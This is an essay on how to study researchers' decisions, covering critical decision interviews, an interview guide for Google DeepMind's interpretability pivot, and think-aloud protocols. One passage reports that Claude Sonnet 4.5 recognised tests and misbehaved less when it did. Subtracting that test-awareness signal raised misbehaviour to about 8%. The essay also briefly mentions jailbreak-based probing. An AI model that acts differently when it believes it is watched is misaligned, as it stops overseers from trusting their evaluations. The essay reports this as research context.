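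Brown and colleagues describe the knowledge audit as quicker than the critical decision method, but their examples show little difference in interview time. Twenty knowledge audits with global business leaders produced over 30 hours of material, and 31 critical decision interviews with emergency commanders produced over 51, so both averaged around an hour and a half. The knowledge audit is more likely to save time in training and analysis. Gore and colleagues gave 22 engineers at a petroleum-additives company three days of training, spread over three months, to interview their expert colleagues. None of the engineers had done research interviewing before.

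Examples collected this way can lose their detail when someone merges them. The table for the business leaders lists "Miss important cues" as a common error, which won't help anyone who doesn't already know which cues are important.

Brown and colleagues recommend the critical decision method for studying a decision itself, and the applied version for finding out what skills a task requires. A lab that wants a checklist for behavioural tests could therefore use a task diagram and a knowledge audit, because its researchers run such tests every week and have many examples to draw on. The applied version is shorter, but it is not enough for studying why someone dropped a project, or for any study that will check the account against dated records, because the answers may come from several half-remembered occasions.

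### The 29 decisions

Price and colleagues adapted the critical decision method to find out what scientists and engineers in different fields have in common. In the first round, they held 22 loose conversations about expertise. They drew up a list of decisions from the first seven conversations, their own reflections and earlier literature, then asked the remaining 15 people to comment on it. In the second round, 31 people each spent about an hour describing how they had solved a particular problem. One physician took part in both rounds, so the study included 52 experts from ten fields, including physics, biology, medicine and several kinds of engineering.

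The team then coded the second round against the list. A coder marked a decision as present if the person stated it, described its outcome, or reported an action that implied a choice. Four coders started with three interviews, and three of them coded two more, adding and rewording decisions along the way. They found no missing decisions after those five interviews. Over the next 11 interviews they merged overlapping decisions, which cut the list from 42 to 29. One coder handled each of the last 15 interviews. On average, an interview contained 85% of the 29 decisions.

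| Decision | Share of interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What are the important features? | 100% | A patient with liver failure had an earlier HIV diagnosis, but some features made his physician doubt it |
| Is the approach working? | 94% | An engineer studying thumb muscles considered whether cadavers were a better choice than a mathematical model |
| How believable is the information? | 77% | A biologist studying ageing arranged to judge blind whether each worm was alive |
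| Is the problem solvable and worth pursuing? | 74% | A biologist whose organisms kept crawling off the plate switched to a strain that did so less |
| How should the problem be divided? | 68% | An ecologist analysed birds separately from other groups of animals |
| Who is the audience? | 55% | A theoretical physicist considered who would care about his method for calculating a property of the muon |

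The physician's team looked for an illness that would explain both the liver failure and a false positive on the HIV test, and arrived at Q fever, a bacterial infection. Price and colleagues found that everyone they interviewed relied on a "predictive framework", a mental model of the key features of a problem and how they affect one another. Experts use the framework to predict results, and so can recognize which results are strange.

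Two coders working independently on two interviews disagreed about one decision in each, for 97% agreement. Chance alone would produce high agreement here because almost every answer was yes. Two people who each said yes to 85% of the items at random would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for one interview and 0.84 for the other. These are good values, but they come from only two transcripts.

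A bigger problem is that the decisions are so broad that it is hard to imagine a research project without them. Anyone who collects data, for example, has decided what data to collect. The coding rules also let coders infer decisions, so if someone described raw data and then a conclusion, the coder could infer that they had decided how to analyse the data. Price and colleagues report that scientists who see the list often say it contains nothing new, and take this as support for its validity. But one would expect the same reaction to a list that was too general to be wrong.

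Price and colleagues recorded that researchers made a choice but not how they made it, because that varied greatly with the field and the individual. Research judgment consists mostly of how researchers make these choices. Their list of choices can still remind an interviewer what to ask about. For example, if a researcher describes a whole project without mentioning whether he believed his data, the interviewer should ask.

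The sample was also limited to acquaintances of the team and their acquaintances, and only one person in the second round was a computer scientist. Everyone described a problem they had eventually solved. Price and colleagues argue that failed projects would involve the same kinds of decisions, but fewer of them or worse choices. That is plausible for a list this general, but the sample still leaves out the cases where a researcher's judgment about when to stop matters most. Studying those cases would require interviews about abandoned projects, in alignment research as in other fields.

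### How theoretical physicists decide what is doable

Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert cognitive processes visible*, kept more of the detail by staying within one field. They interviewed 11 theoretical physicists for 60 to 90 minutes each about a recently completed project, and closely analysed five of the interviews. They combined the two methods by having the interviewer and physicist first write out the stages of the project in a shared document, then go back through them with deepening questions such as "How did you know it was doable and significant?" They coded the transcripts for actions, cues and the reasoning that connected them.

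All 11 did a good deal of planning that never appeared in their papers. The five whose interviews the team analysed were either fairly sure of the outcome before they began detailed calculations, or at least confident of getting something useful. They reached that point in different ways:

- Two did quick calculations or simulations. An astrophysicist first checked whether a proposed mechanism had enough energy to produce the magnetic field he wanted to explain. If it didn't, there was no point in going further.
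- Three recognised the problem as one they already had the tools for.
- Three read, studied and talked to colleagues. One spent over a year learning fluid mechanics, taught a course and wrote a book on it, and only then found a part of the subject that he understood better than almost anyone in the field.
- One reproduced the results of the paper she wanted to extend, to prove to herself that she had the skills.

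Critical decision interviews can be good at recovering knowledge like the astrophysicist's check. It is specific, he can state it in a sentence, and a student can use it the next day. The physicists' confidence about outcomes is weaker evidence. One said that on almost every project they have a hunch about what will happen, but she was talking about work that had succeeded. People who know how something turned out tend to remember it as more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

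### How the answers go wrong, and what to do about it

The main safeguard against hindsight is to keep the outcome out of the conversation for as long as possible. At each decision point, the interviewer can cover the later part of the timeline and ask what the researcher expected then, and what result would have surprised him. Questions that invite hindsight, such as what he would do differently now, belong in the last pass, and the interviewer should record the answers separately from his memories. Better still, she can ask about a project whose result isn't in yet. She won't know whether the decision was a good one, but the researcher can't have adjusted his reasons to fit the result.

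People also tidy their memories of a decision, however it turned out, by dropping dead ends and putting the steps into a sensible order. Price and colleagues heard very different sequences of decisions and could not tell whether the experts had worked differently or just told their stories differently. It helps to ask about a recent case and to have the interviewer retell the account, because mistakes in the retelling prompt corrections, as with the day and a half at other layers.

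People recall what they did more reliably than why they did it. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe why they did something and offer a plausible explanation instead. Price and colleagues reply that they only needed to know that a choice had occurred, which people remember better and the team could check against what the person did next. For example, one physician recalled reconsidering a diagnosis because the patient had seemed honest. He then ordered more tests, so the coders could tell he had made a choice without knowing whether that was his real reason. This is a good defence of their study, but it doesn't work for a study of cues, which has to identify the reasons themselves.

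Brown and colleagues say that cognitive task analysis does not aim at an exact record of what happened, and that how far an account counts as true depends on the researcher's philosophical position. That is not good enough for someone who plans to teach from the results, because a student who learns to watch for a cue that the expert only thinks he used may be wasting her time. A reported cue should count as a hypothesis until someone has tested whether it separates good results from bad ones.

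Repeating the interview would show how stable an account is. A second interviewer who hasn't seen the first transcript could ask about the same case three months later and compare the decision points and reasons. The studies of scientists described here report no such test. Price and colleagues, like Harenčárová, measured agreement between coders. Her two coders' agreement exceeded 0.617, which she treats as the lowest acceptable value, on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. But coders can agree perfectly about a transcript that the interviewee would later contradict. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare research, lists questionable reliability among the drawbacks of the parent method. A matching second account would be better evidence about the events than about the reasons, because a researcher who has presented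 the work many times will repeat the same explanation whether or not it is true.

Leading questions are the easiest fault to correct. Price and colleagues' interview guide pairs questions about specific choices with more general ones, and marks the general ones as preferred. "Why did you pick that method over other possible methods?" assumes that the researcher compared methods. "How did you decide which way to go first?" assumes less, and "What did you do next?" assumes almost nothing. The interviewer can start with questions like the last one and become more specific only when the researcher has nothing to add.

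Interviewers can also know too little. An interviewer who has never trained a probe won't see why 26% is more interesting than 50%, and won't ask about it. Brown and colleagues want interviewers to become "quasi-experts" who know the field's terms and procedures. Price and colleagues found that even coding the transcripts often required a high level of expertise in the discipline.

An interviewer who knows the field too well causes less obvious problems. When a researcher says "the number looked off," an insider might not ask what was off about it, because it would have looked off to her too, and the explanation never gets recorded. She may also fill in gaps when she codes the transcript. In 40 of the 65 cases where Price and colleagues marked a decision or theme as implied, the coder had relied on knowledge of the field. One remedy is to send two people, an insider to follow the story and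 an outsider to ask the obvious questions. An insider working alone can ask the researcher to explain each step as he would to a first-week student, and have someone from another field check the transcript for passages that only specialists would understand.

A difference in status can ruin an interview between people who are otherwise well matched. In one of the engineers' practice sessions, Gore and colleagues noticed that the interview produced little information. The expert was confident that he had given solid information, but his answers had been monosyllabic and at times condescending, which the trainees attributed to a difference in seniority. Participants who had better conversations said it helped when the interviewer varied the questions and summed up at key points. A doctoral student interviewing the head of a lab may get the same short answers. AHRQ also warns that people may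 be reluctant to take part when their performance may come under scrutiny, and a researcher whose funders might read about his decisions has good reason to be careful. The interviewer should settle who will see the transcript before asking about results the researcher doubted.

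## Interviews about pivots and abandoned projects in alignment research

Deciding to give up on a problem, or to move a whole team to a different one, can waste or save years. Alignment researchers have given many interviews, but mostly about their opinions rather than decisions like these.

### What interviewers have asked

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 conversations of 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates had interviewed another 86 people for an academic study. In the interviews, Gates laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI and discussed them with the researchers. This is a sensible way to learn how people respond to an argument, but it also lets the interviewer influence the answers. When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

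FAR AI, a safety research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and which research would reduce the risk most. The interviewer also asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and people mentioned too much theoretical argument and too much insularity. None of the standard questions was about the interviewee's own mistakes.

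Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn their views on human-subjects research. This study also records opinions, but it is useful for planning interviews. Technical researchers tended to value human-subjects research less than others did, so the people whose decisions are most worth studying may be the hardest to persuade that interviews provide evidence.

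Two projects came closer to studying decisions. One of them, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), reports 22 interviews with people who deliberately try to make language models misbehave. The interviewers asked them to explain the decisions in their work, but went topic by topic, from datasets to categories of harm to evaluation, and did not follow one case from start to finish.

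The other is *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022), a research agenda from the alignment company Conjecture. Shimi's team asked a handful of alignment researchers what held up their work and how they spent their time. The activities they most often called difficult and laborious were running experiments, formalising intuitions, unifying scattered insights and proving theorems. Shimi cautioned against taking this list at face value, because people describe their difficulties in terms of the method they already use. He notes that Faraday worked out the main principles of electromagnetism without formalising them. A reader of the agenda suggested also interviewing researchers outside alignment who manage without a given method. A co-author replied that he hadn't thought of this, and that he expected studying the history of science to be more efficient.

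Nobody appears to have published a critical decision study of alignment researchers. One could easily exist under another name or in a lab's internal files, so a claim to be the first would need another search.

### The DeepMind interpretability pivot

A few teams have publicly explained a change of direction, and the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has done so several times. The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for a concept a person could recognise. They scored the autoencoders on how closely the rewritten activity matched the original and how few entries they needed.

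In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether the tool helped detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to drop its refusals) that the detector had never seen. They expected a probe built on a few dictionary entries to ignore superficial quirks and so work better on new jailbreaks. Ordinary probes did almost perfectly. Probes built on about 20 entries fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap. The team called this result, on its own, "disheartening but not enough to pivot on". It put this line of research aside for the time being because several parallel projects had been similarly disappointing.

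Those projects were less independent than they sound. One produced *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both that paper and the team's own report, so an interviewer who had not compared the author lists would have counted the same people's doubts twice.

Nanda, who runs the team, described a wider change of mind to Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview recorded on 17 and 21 July 2025. He said he had moved from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He still thought it had been right to see how far the ambitious approach would go, but he no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive.

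On 1 December 2025 the team set out its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers should pick a goal that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" (an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal), and then try the simplest methods first. Nanda presented the argument the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

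| Account | Reasons given | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, spring 2025 | Probes built on autoencoders lost to simpler ones, and parallel projects also had negative results | Why the team decided to run this test when it did |
| 80,000 Hours interview, July 2025 | Models turned out too messy to understand fully | Which results changed his mind, and when |
| Google DeepMind, 1 December 2025 | Newer models show behaviour worth studying, ambitious work had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggle with complex tasks | Who on the team disagreed |
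| Nanda's talk, 2 December 2025 | Half a year spent improving the scores taught him little, and a crude method worked on a new model | What made the team start asking what the tool was for |

The crude method in the last row shows how easily an interviewer could pick the wrong cause. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in internal activity between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda opened his talk with this case and called it "pretty influential" in his thinking, but the team had written in a footnote the day before that it was "not a crux" because the lessons came from many projects. Nanda had already described his change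 of mind in July, and Anthropic released the model at the end of September, so the case may have strengthened his conviction but can't have started it. People explaining a decision tend to cite the clearest example, which may not be the earliest.

The accounts also don't identify the result that first raised doubt. The doubt may predate any bad result, because someone had to decide to stop improving the scores and ask what the tool could do. According to Nanda, this happened after the first half of 2024. It was probably the most important decision in the story, but the team has published very little about who suggested it or what prompted it.

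Smith and colleagues wrote that if the autoencoder had beaten the simpler method, or come close while working differently, they would have taken that as a sign to keep refining it. They would also consider returning to the project if they saw an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They published these conditions after seeing the results and did not quantify them.

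The December post mentions "internal disagreement within the team" over how much to prioritize undirected, curiosity-driven research, but doesn't name anyone who disagreed. In it, the team thanks Rohin Shah, a co-author of the spring report, for having been right about many of these points "well before we were". So at least one person close to the team had made the case earlier without persuading the others, and a good interviewer would ask what they had said to him.

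### An interview guide for a pivot

The questions below are for a member of that team, but most would suit any pivot if the documents were replaced. The interviewer should first hear the researcher's own account and put its events in order, as in the critical decision method. She should ask each question before showing him the related document, or he will remember the document rather than what happened.

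| Question | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|
| "At the start of 2024, what did you expect to be able to do with autoencoders by the end of the year?" | Plans and requests for computing time from that winter |
| "When did you first wonder whether it would work? What was on your screen?" | Messages and slides from 2024. The talk suggests unease well before the test on harmful prompts |
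| "What did you do the following week?" | Code history and job logs |
| "Had anyone already told you so? What did you answer?" | Comments on drafts, and the thanks to Shah |
| "How did the idea of testing on harmful prompts come up?" | The first document that mentions the test |
| "After the first poor results, what made you adapt the autoencoders to chat data?" | The spring report, and the dates of the runs |
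| "What result would have made you carry on?" | Any prediction written down before the runs finished |
| "Which other groups' results did you know about then, and how did you hear of them?" | Publication dates and author lists |
| "What else could the team have done with the time?" | The spring report, which names several new directions |
| "Who wanted to carry on, and what was their best argument?" | Meeting notes, and a separate interview with that person |
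| "Which day did the work actually stop?" | Staff assignments and the last large training run |
| "What would you expect to see by the end of 2027 if the pivot was a mistake?" | Nothing yet. Date the answer and keep it |

The sixth question is about when to stop repairing a method, a decision that is easy to overlook. The team adapted its autoencoders because it was disappointed and wanted to be sure the comparison was fair, then tried several variants of the procedure, which made little difference. A researcher who stops after one repair may abandon a good idea because of a fixable flaw, but one who always tries another repair may never abandon anything. The report doesn't explain how the team knew it had done enough, which is the kind of judgment a student would like to learn.

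If an answer and a document disagree, the interviewer should ask about the difference and record both versions. Suppose the researcher dates his first doubt to the harmful-prompt results, but in a message from the previous summer he complained that the scores meant nothing. He may have forgotten, or he may only count doubts he acted on. The interviewer should be somewhat sceptical of the documents too. The December post is an appeal for other researchers to change direction, so it gives the reasons its authors thought would persuade people. The spring report is better evidence of what the team thought that spring, and private notes would be better still.

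The spring report has eight authors, and an interviewer could ask each of them separately when they first had doubts and what caused them. If five of them name the same unpublished plot, that is fairly good evidence that the plot mattered. If all eight bring up Sonnet 4.5, they are probably just repeating what they heard in the talk.

### Defensive answers and confidential ones

People who have changed direction may be frank about the old choice and defensive about the new one. The DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with autoencoders. This candid admission also supports the team's case for working differently now, and it doesn't show whether anyone could have seen the errors at the time. The interviewer can ask which parts of the old project the researcher would repeat knowing only what they knew then, and what has gone badly since the pivot.

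Admissions that don't help the speaker's case are more convincing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an account of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders "initially tricked" the researchers. The advantage repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong, simple method to compare against. They also admitted that they had really wanted the autoencoders to win. An interviewer could ask about the first time the advantage disappeared and look at the code for the weak comparison.

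Employers limit what researchers can say, and an interviewer can do little about that beyond offering sensible terms. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a good model. Its interviewers talked to researchers at leading AI companies and to former employees. They kept participants anonymous by default, let them skip questions and showed them their quotations before publication.

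Anonymity works less well for pivots, because any detailed account of a well-known pivot identifies the team. The interviewer could change the technical details, publish only patterns across several cases, or get the employer's agreement to a named case. If participants can delete quotations, she should report how many they deleted and which questions those quotations answered. Former employees can often speak more freely, but they may still be bound by confidentiality agreements, and some will have left because they disagreed.

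Some questions are unlikely to get an informative answer on the record. The December post denies that the team changed course to prove itself useful to Google, on the grounds that the team has a lot of autonomy. That may well be true, but a team publishing under its employer's name would probably not have published the opposite. The dates on which managers set budgets or reassigned staff would be better evidence, if the company lets anyone see them.

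### Judging a pivot before the result is in

An interview study usually needs some idea of which decisions were good, and nobody can yet say whether the DeepMind team was right to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later evidence is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite scoring about 71% on a standard measure of reconstruction. This supports the team's suspicion that its 2024 scores meant little. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. The DeepMind team had reached much the same view and kept autoencoders for that purpose.

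These results concern only one tool. To know more generally whether interpretability researchers make more progress with short, testable projects than with open-ended study, one would have to know what the team would have found if it had carried on. A commenter on the December post objected that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. The team, which had already conceded that undirected work might produce the biggest insights, replied that too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it.

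An interviewer can still judge the quality of the reasoning without knowing the outcome. She can check whether the team considered the evidence against its choice, whether it said in advance what would change its mind, and whether its conclusion was stronger than the results allowed. Reviewers who know the field will sometimes disagree about these judgments. The answer to the last question in the guide is easier to verify. A researcher might predict, for example, that if he is wrong, a rival group will have produced a certain kind of result by 2027, and someone can check that year whether it has.

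### Finding the projects nobody mentions

Pivots explained in a blog post are easier to study than most abandoned work, which leaves much less behind. Smith and colleagues published their results informally because they didn't consider them a good fit for a paper, and a less prominent team might not have published them at all. Anyone who studies decisions through papers will miss nearly all of this work. For example, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) includes rules for writing test questions about how researchers present their work. They require the researchers' choice to come "only from the supplied paper", so a project that never produced a paper can't be the source of a question.

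Researchers asked to nominate an abandoned project will choose one with a good story, so it is better to start from a list made while the projects were still active. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) publicly lists research agendas, with some of the people involved and an estimate of staff for each. An interviewer could compare it with an earlier edition, pick out the agendas that have vanished and ask what happened, though some will only have been renamed or merged. The list also assigns people to agendas loosely. Its entry on pragmatic interpretability includes the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the names are better treated as leads than as a staff list.

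Such a register won't include projects that lasted only a month. To find those, the interviewer needs a lab's planning documents or the project proposals from a training programme. Suppose a planning document from January 2025 lists 30 projects, of which nine became papers, six are still running and 15 stopped (the figures are invented). She could draw six at random from the 15 that stopped and six from the others, and ask the researchers on all 12 the same questions about the same months. The projects that didn't stop probably had bad weeks too. If she left them out, she might conclude that a bad result in week three makes people stop, even if almost everyone had one and many carried on.

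Successful projects also contain abandoned attempts. The DeepMind team describes a project in which junior researchers it supervised tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in all of its training data. Several methods and datasets failed before they found one that worked. The team calls its history of the project "stylised", which is a reason to be cautious about using published histories as data. But decisions to drop an attempt within a project are common and recent, and people may be less embarrassed to discuss them than decisions to abandon a whole project.

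A lab could also interview researchers soon after they decide whether to continue a project. The DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is working, and to drop it if there are no signs of promise. It recommends that anyone who wants more time set a new limit and extend only once. Because these deadlines are known in advance, an interviewer could arrange to talk to the researchers within a day or two of each one, whatever they decided. Their memories would be fresh, and the sample wouldn't favor decisions that make good stories. The interviewer would also learn whether the team follows its own rule.

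Many people will still refuse. Gates reported a response rate of usually under 5% among researchers who had submitted papers to the big machine-learning conferences, which favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare. People with an embarrassing project to discuss may be harder to recruit. Working from a list at least lets the interviewer report how many owners of stopped projects refused and how many owners of continuing projects did.

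## Recording researchers as they think aloud

Even a well-run interview relies on memory, and psychologists have distrusted experts' accounts of their own skill for more than a century. Ericsson's *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought* recounts that Alfred Binet found in the 1890s that some experts' reports contradicted each other. In the rare cases where somebody could check a reported strategy against the expert's performance, the two did not match.

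A researcher who thinks aloud while choosing an experiment doesn't have to remember the decision later. The risk is reactivity, where having to talk about a task changes how someone does it.

### When talking changes the thinking

Think-aloud studies usually rely on a theory that Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out. People can report what they are attending to at that moment, because it is in short-term memory, and the effect of reporting it depends on how much extra work the report takes. They distinguish three levels:

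- Level 1: the person says something that is already in words, such as a number in a sum.
- Level 2: the person puts into words something held in another form, such as the shape of a curve.
- Level 3: the person does something beyond the task in order to report. She may have to pick out one kind of thought, like a driver who announces every traffic hazard, or work out a reason for what she did.

Reports at the first two levels should not change the order of a person's thoughts. Level 3 reports make her attend to information she would not otherwise have considered, which can change what she does next.

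Suppose a researcher is looking at a plot of a probe's accuracy at each layer of a model. If she says "Peak at twelve, then it drops, huh," that is a Level 2 verbalization. If someone asks why she is interested in layer twelve, she has to find a reason, and she may notice that she doesn't have a good one and go back to check layer eight. That would improve her experiment, but the recording would no longer show how she would have thought without the question.

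Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, use mental multiplication to show what thinking aloud sounds like. Someone working out 24 × 36 might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". Each phrase matches a step in the calculation. First, 6 × 4 is 24, so carry the 2; then 6 × 2, plus 2, is 14, which makes 144; and 30 × 24 is 720. People who are thinking aloud speak in incomplete phrases and seldom correct their mistakes. Neat sentences with defined terms suggest that the speaker has started explaining.

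Explaining thoughts to a listener can change them, because the speaker has to spell them out, check that they make sense, and repair them when they don't. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly strategies, which are easier to describe. They cite an experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves understood and remembered more than a control group. Someone who studied a researcher's judgment by asking for explanations would therefore record more methodical thinking than the researcher uses in everyday work.

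Even a good protocol has gaps. Experts tend to leave out automatic steps, and the protocol also misses the intermediate steps of recognising something, because those never enter short-term memory. Under a heavy mental load, experts talk less or stop talking. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The gaps may be smaller for hard problems than for routine ones. According to Ericsson and Simon's later article, experts who think aloud on tasks typical of their field do voice their planning, evaluation and reasoning.

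### The dispute over verbal reports

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review is the best-known case against trusting what people say about their own minds. They collected experiments in which people could not report what had influenced a judgment. Some were unaware that a critical stimulus had been there, some that their response had changed, and some that they had drawn an inference. When people explained their motives, they identified the real influences no better than outside observers did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often base their plausible explanations on general theories about what causes what, not on memory.

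Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was too loose. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that people "often" or "sometimes" fail, without working out when, and had no model of how people produce reports. They also conceded that a person knows the focus of his attention, his sensations, evaluations and plans, and the intermediate results of his thinking, all of which people can report according to Ericsson and Simon's model. The experiments in the review were not designed to find out what people remembered of their thinking, and most did not use questions that would bring out such memories.

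Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that what people said *during* a task was inconsistent with their behaviour. In it, Verplanck and Oskamp had people state a rule while sorting cards into two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time, so they seemed to sort better than their stated rules would allow. Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that guessing explains the difference. Someone who knows the rule for 44% of the cards and guesses on the rest will get half of the guesses right, for a total of 72%. When Dulany and O'Connell examined the individual trials, they found that people had put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408.

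In their reply, Ericsson and Simon defend reports of what somebody attended to. Interviewers also want to know causes, and Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people asked for causes will often infer them. In the minute with the chart, a recording could establish that the older researcher noticed the zero before he opened the transcripts, but not that the zero made him suspicious, though the order of events makes that likely. The theory is also hard to refute from protocols alone, because its defenders can explain any omission from a report by saying that the person never attended to what was left out. Ericsson and Simon admitted that they could only speculate about what people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had attended to until someone ran studies designed to find out.

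Interviewers who keep pressing for an explanation may get a wrong one, as happened in one of their cases. A boy playing a wheel of fortune had learned to predict from a pattern whether he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a wrong description.

### How much reactivity there is

In 1980 only a handful of experiments supported the claim that thinking aloud does not harm performance. In 2011 Ericsson and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 94 comparisons between people who talked during a task and people who did the same task silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had an average correlation with performance of r = −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Every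 kind of talking tended to make people slower.

This result strongly supports the distinction between talking and explaining, and it suggests that talking does little harm to accuracy on tasks with right answers. But an average effect near zero can hide tasks where talking helps and tasks where it hurts. Later experimenters have reported that talking hinders people when they recognise faces or solve insight problems, where the solution arrives suddenly, and noticing that a plot looks wrong may be similar to both. Two more recent studies, with 201 participants in total, found no disruption on verbal reasoning puzzles. Nobody can mark the choice of a next experiment as right or wrong in the same way, so it would be hard to show that researchers choose equally well while talking, and two people with equal scores may still have reasoned differently.

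Because thinking aloud slows people down, someone who normally glances at ten transcripts before a meeting may get through six, and an observer could think they chose to read only six.

### Instructions, transcripts and coding

Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, recorded psychologists as they designed a taste test. His instructions are a usable model. He asked people to say everything they were thinking from start to finish, without planning their words, and to talk as if to themselves. He also warned them that the experimenter would ask them to resume if they fell silent for long. Ericsson and Simon recommend following the instructions with simple practice tasks, such as multiplication, because the habit of explaining oneself to a listener is deeply ingrained, especially in students. Most alignment researchers present their work every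 week, so the habit is probably at least as strong in them.

During the task, the observer should say only "keep talking". Asking "What are you thinking?" prompts researchers to describe their thoughts rather than voice them, and asking "Why did you do that?" prompts them to explain their thoughts (Level 3). Nodding or looking puzzled can also prompt descriptions or explanations, so it helps if the observer sits out of sight.

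The transcriber should keep false starts, repetitions and unfinished sentences, and timestamp each line so that a reader can match the words to what was on the screen. Rewriting "Can't be right, the, no, it's the same seed" as "I checked whether the seed was the same" loses information. The next step is segmentation, or cutting the transcript into units small enough to hold one idea. Schraagen mostly used sentences as units.

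The categories for coding should come from an analysis of the task and from practice material, because a researcher who invents them while reading the transcripts will tend to choose ones that fit what she hoped to find. Schraagen typed 58 units from an earlier set of recordings onto cards and had six people who knew experimental design sort them into as many groups as they liked. He derived four categories from the cards they often grouped together, then adjusted the categories to fit his analysis of the task. But he coded the recordings alone, reasoning that key words made the coding fairly objective.

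A second coder is worth the trouble. Suppose two people each code the same 50 segments from an alignment researcher's session (the figures are invented):

| First coder | Second: interprets a result | Second: chooses a next step | Second: carries out a step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interprets a result | 14 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Chooses a next step | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Carries out a step | 1 | 2 | 19 | 22 |
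| Total | 17 | 12 | 21 | 50 |

They agree on the diagonal, 14 + 7 + 19 = 40 segments, or 80%. To find how much of this chance would produce, multiply the two coders' totals for each category, add the products and divide by 50²:

(18 × 17 + 10 × 12 + 22 × 21) / 2,500 = 888 / 2,500 = 0.355

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.69

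An agreement figure of 0.69, which many people would accept, is less reassuring for a study of decisions. Of the 15 segments that at least one coder marked as choosing a next step, the coders agreed on only seven. The easy category, typing and running things, raises the overall figure. A study should therefore report agreement separately for the category it focuses on, and the coders should discuss the eight disputed segments before continuing.

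### Designing a taste test

Schraagen gave 19 people the same deliberately vague problem. In it, the manufacturer of Coca-Cola has received complaints that the drink doesn't taste as good as it used to, and wants to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Nine participants were undergraduates who had designed one or two experiments, and three were graduate students. Three were psychologists with at least ten years' experience designing experiments on topics other than the senses, and four had at least ten years' experience in research on the senses. The table gives averages per person from Schraagen's report.

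| | Undergraduates | Graduate students | Design experts | Sensory researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Solutions proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Remarks on the problem before starting a design | 2.2 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Times they ran through a procedure in their heads and stopped to apply a design principle | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Details they came back to and refined | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

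One of three design experts imagined his taster receiving a drink and realised that its taste might affect the next one. He suggested bread, a pause or a neutral drink in between, but left the choice open because he was not an expert on taste. He also asked what he would do with the data from possible designs, and dropped two because he had no good answer. This questioning took up half his time, and neither of the other two experts did it.

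The sensory researchers re-examined the question. One wondered whether complaints about taste had anything to do with taste, and listed other possible causes, including changes in the raw materials, detergent left in the bottles and poor marketing. The undergraduates mostly chose a rating scale or questionnaire straight away. Many thought of the "Pepsi challenge" because of a television commercial, but that tests what people prefer, not what they taste.

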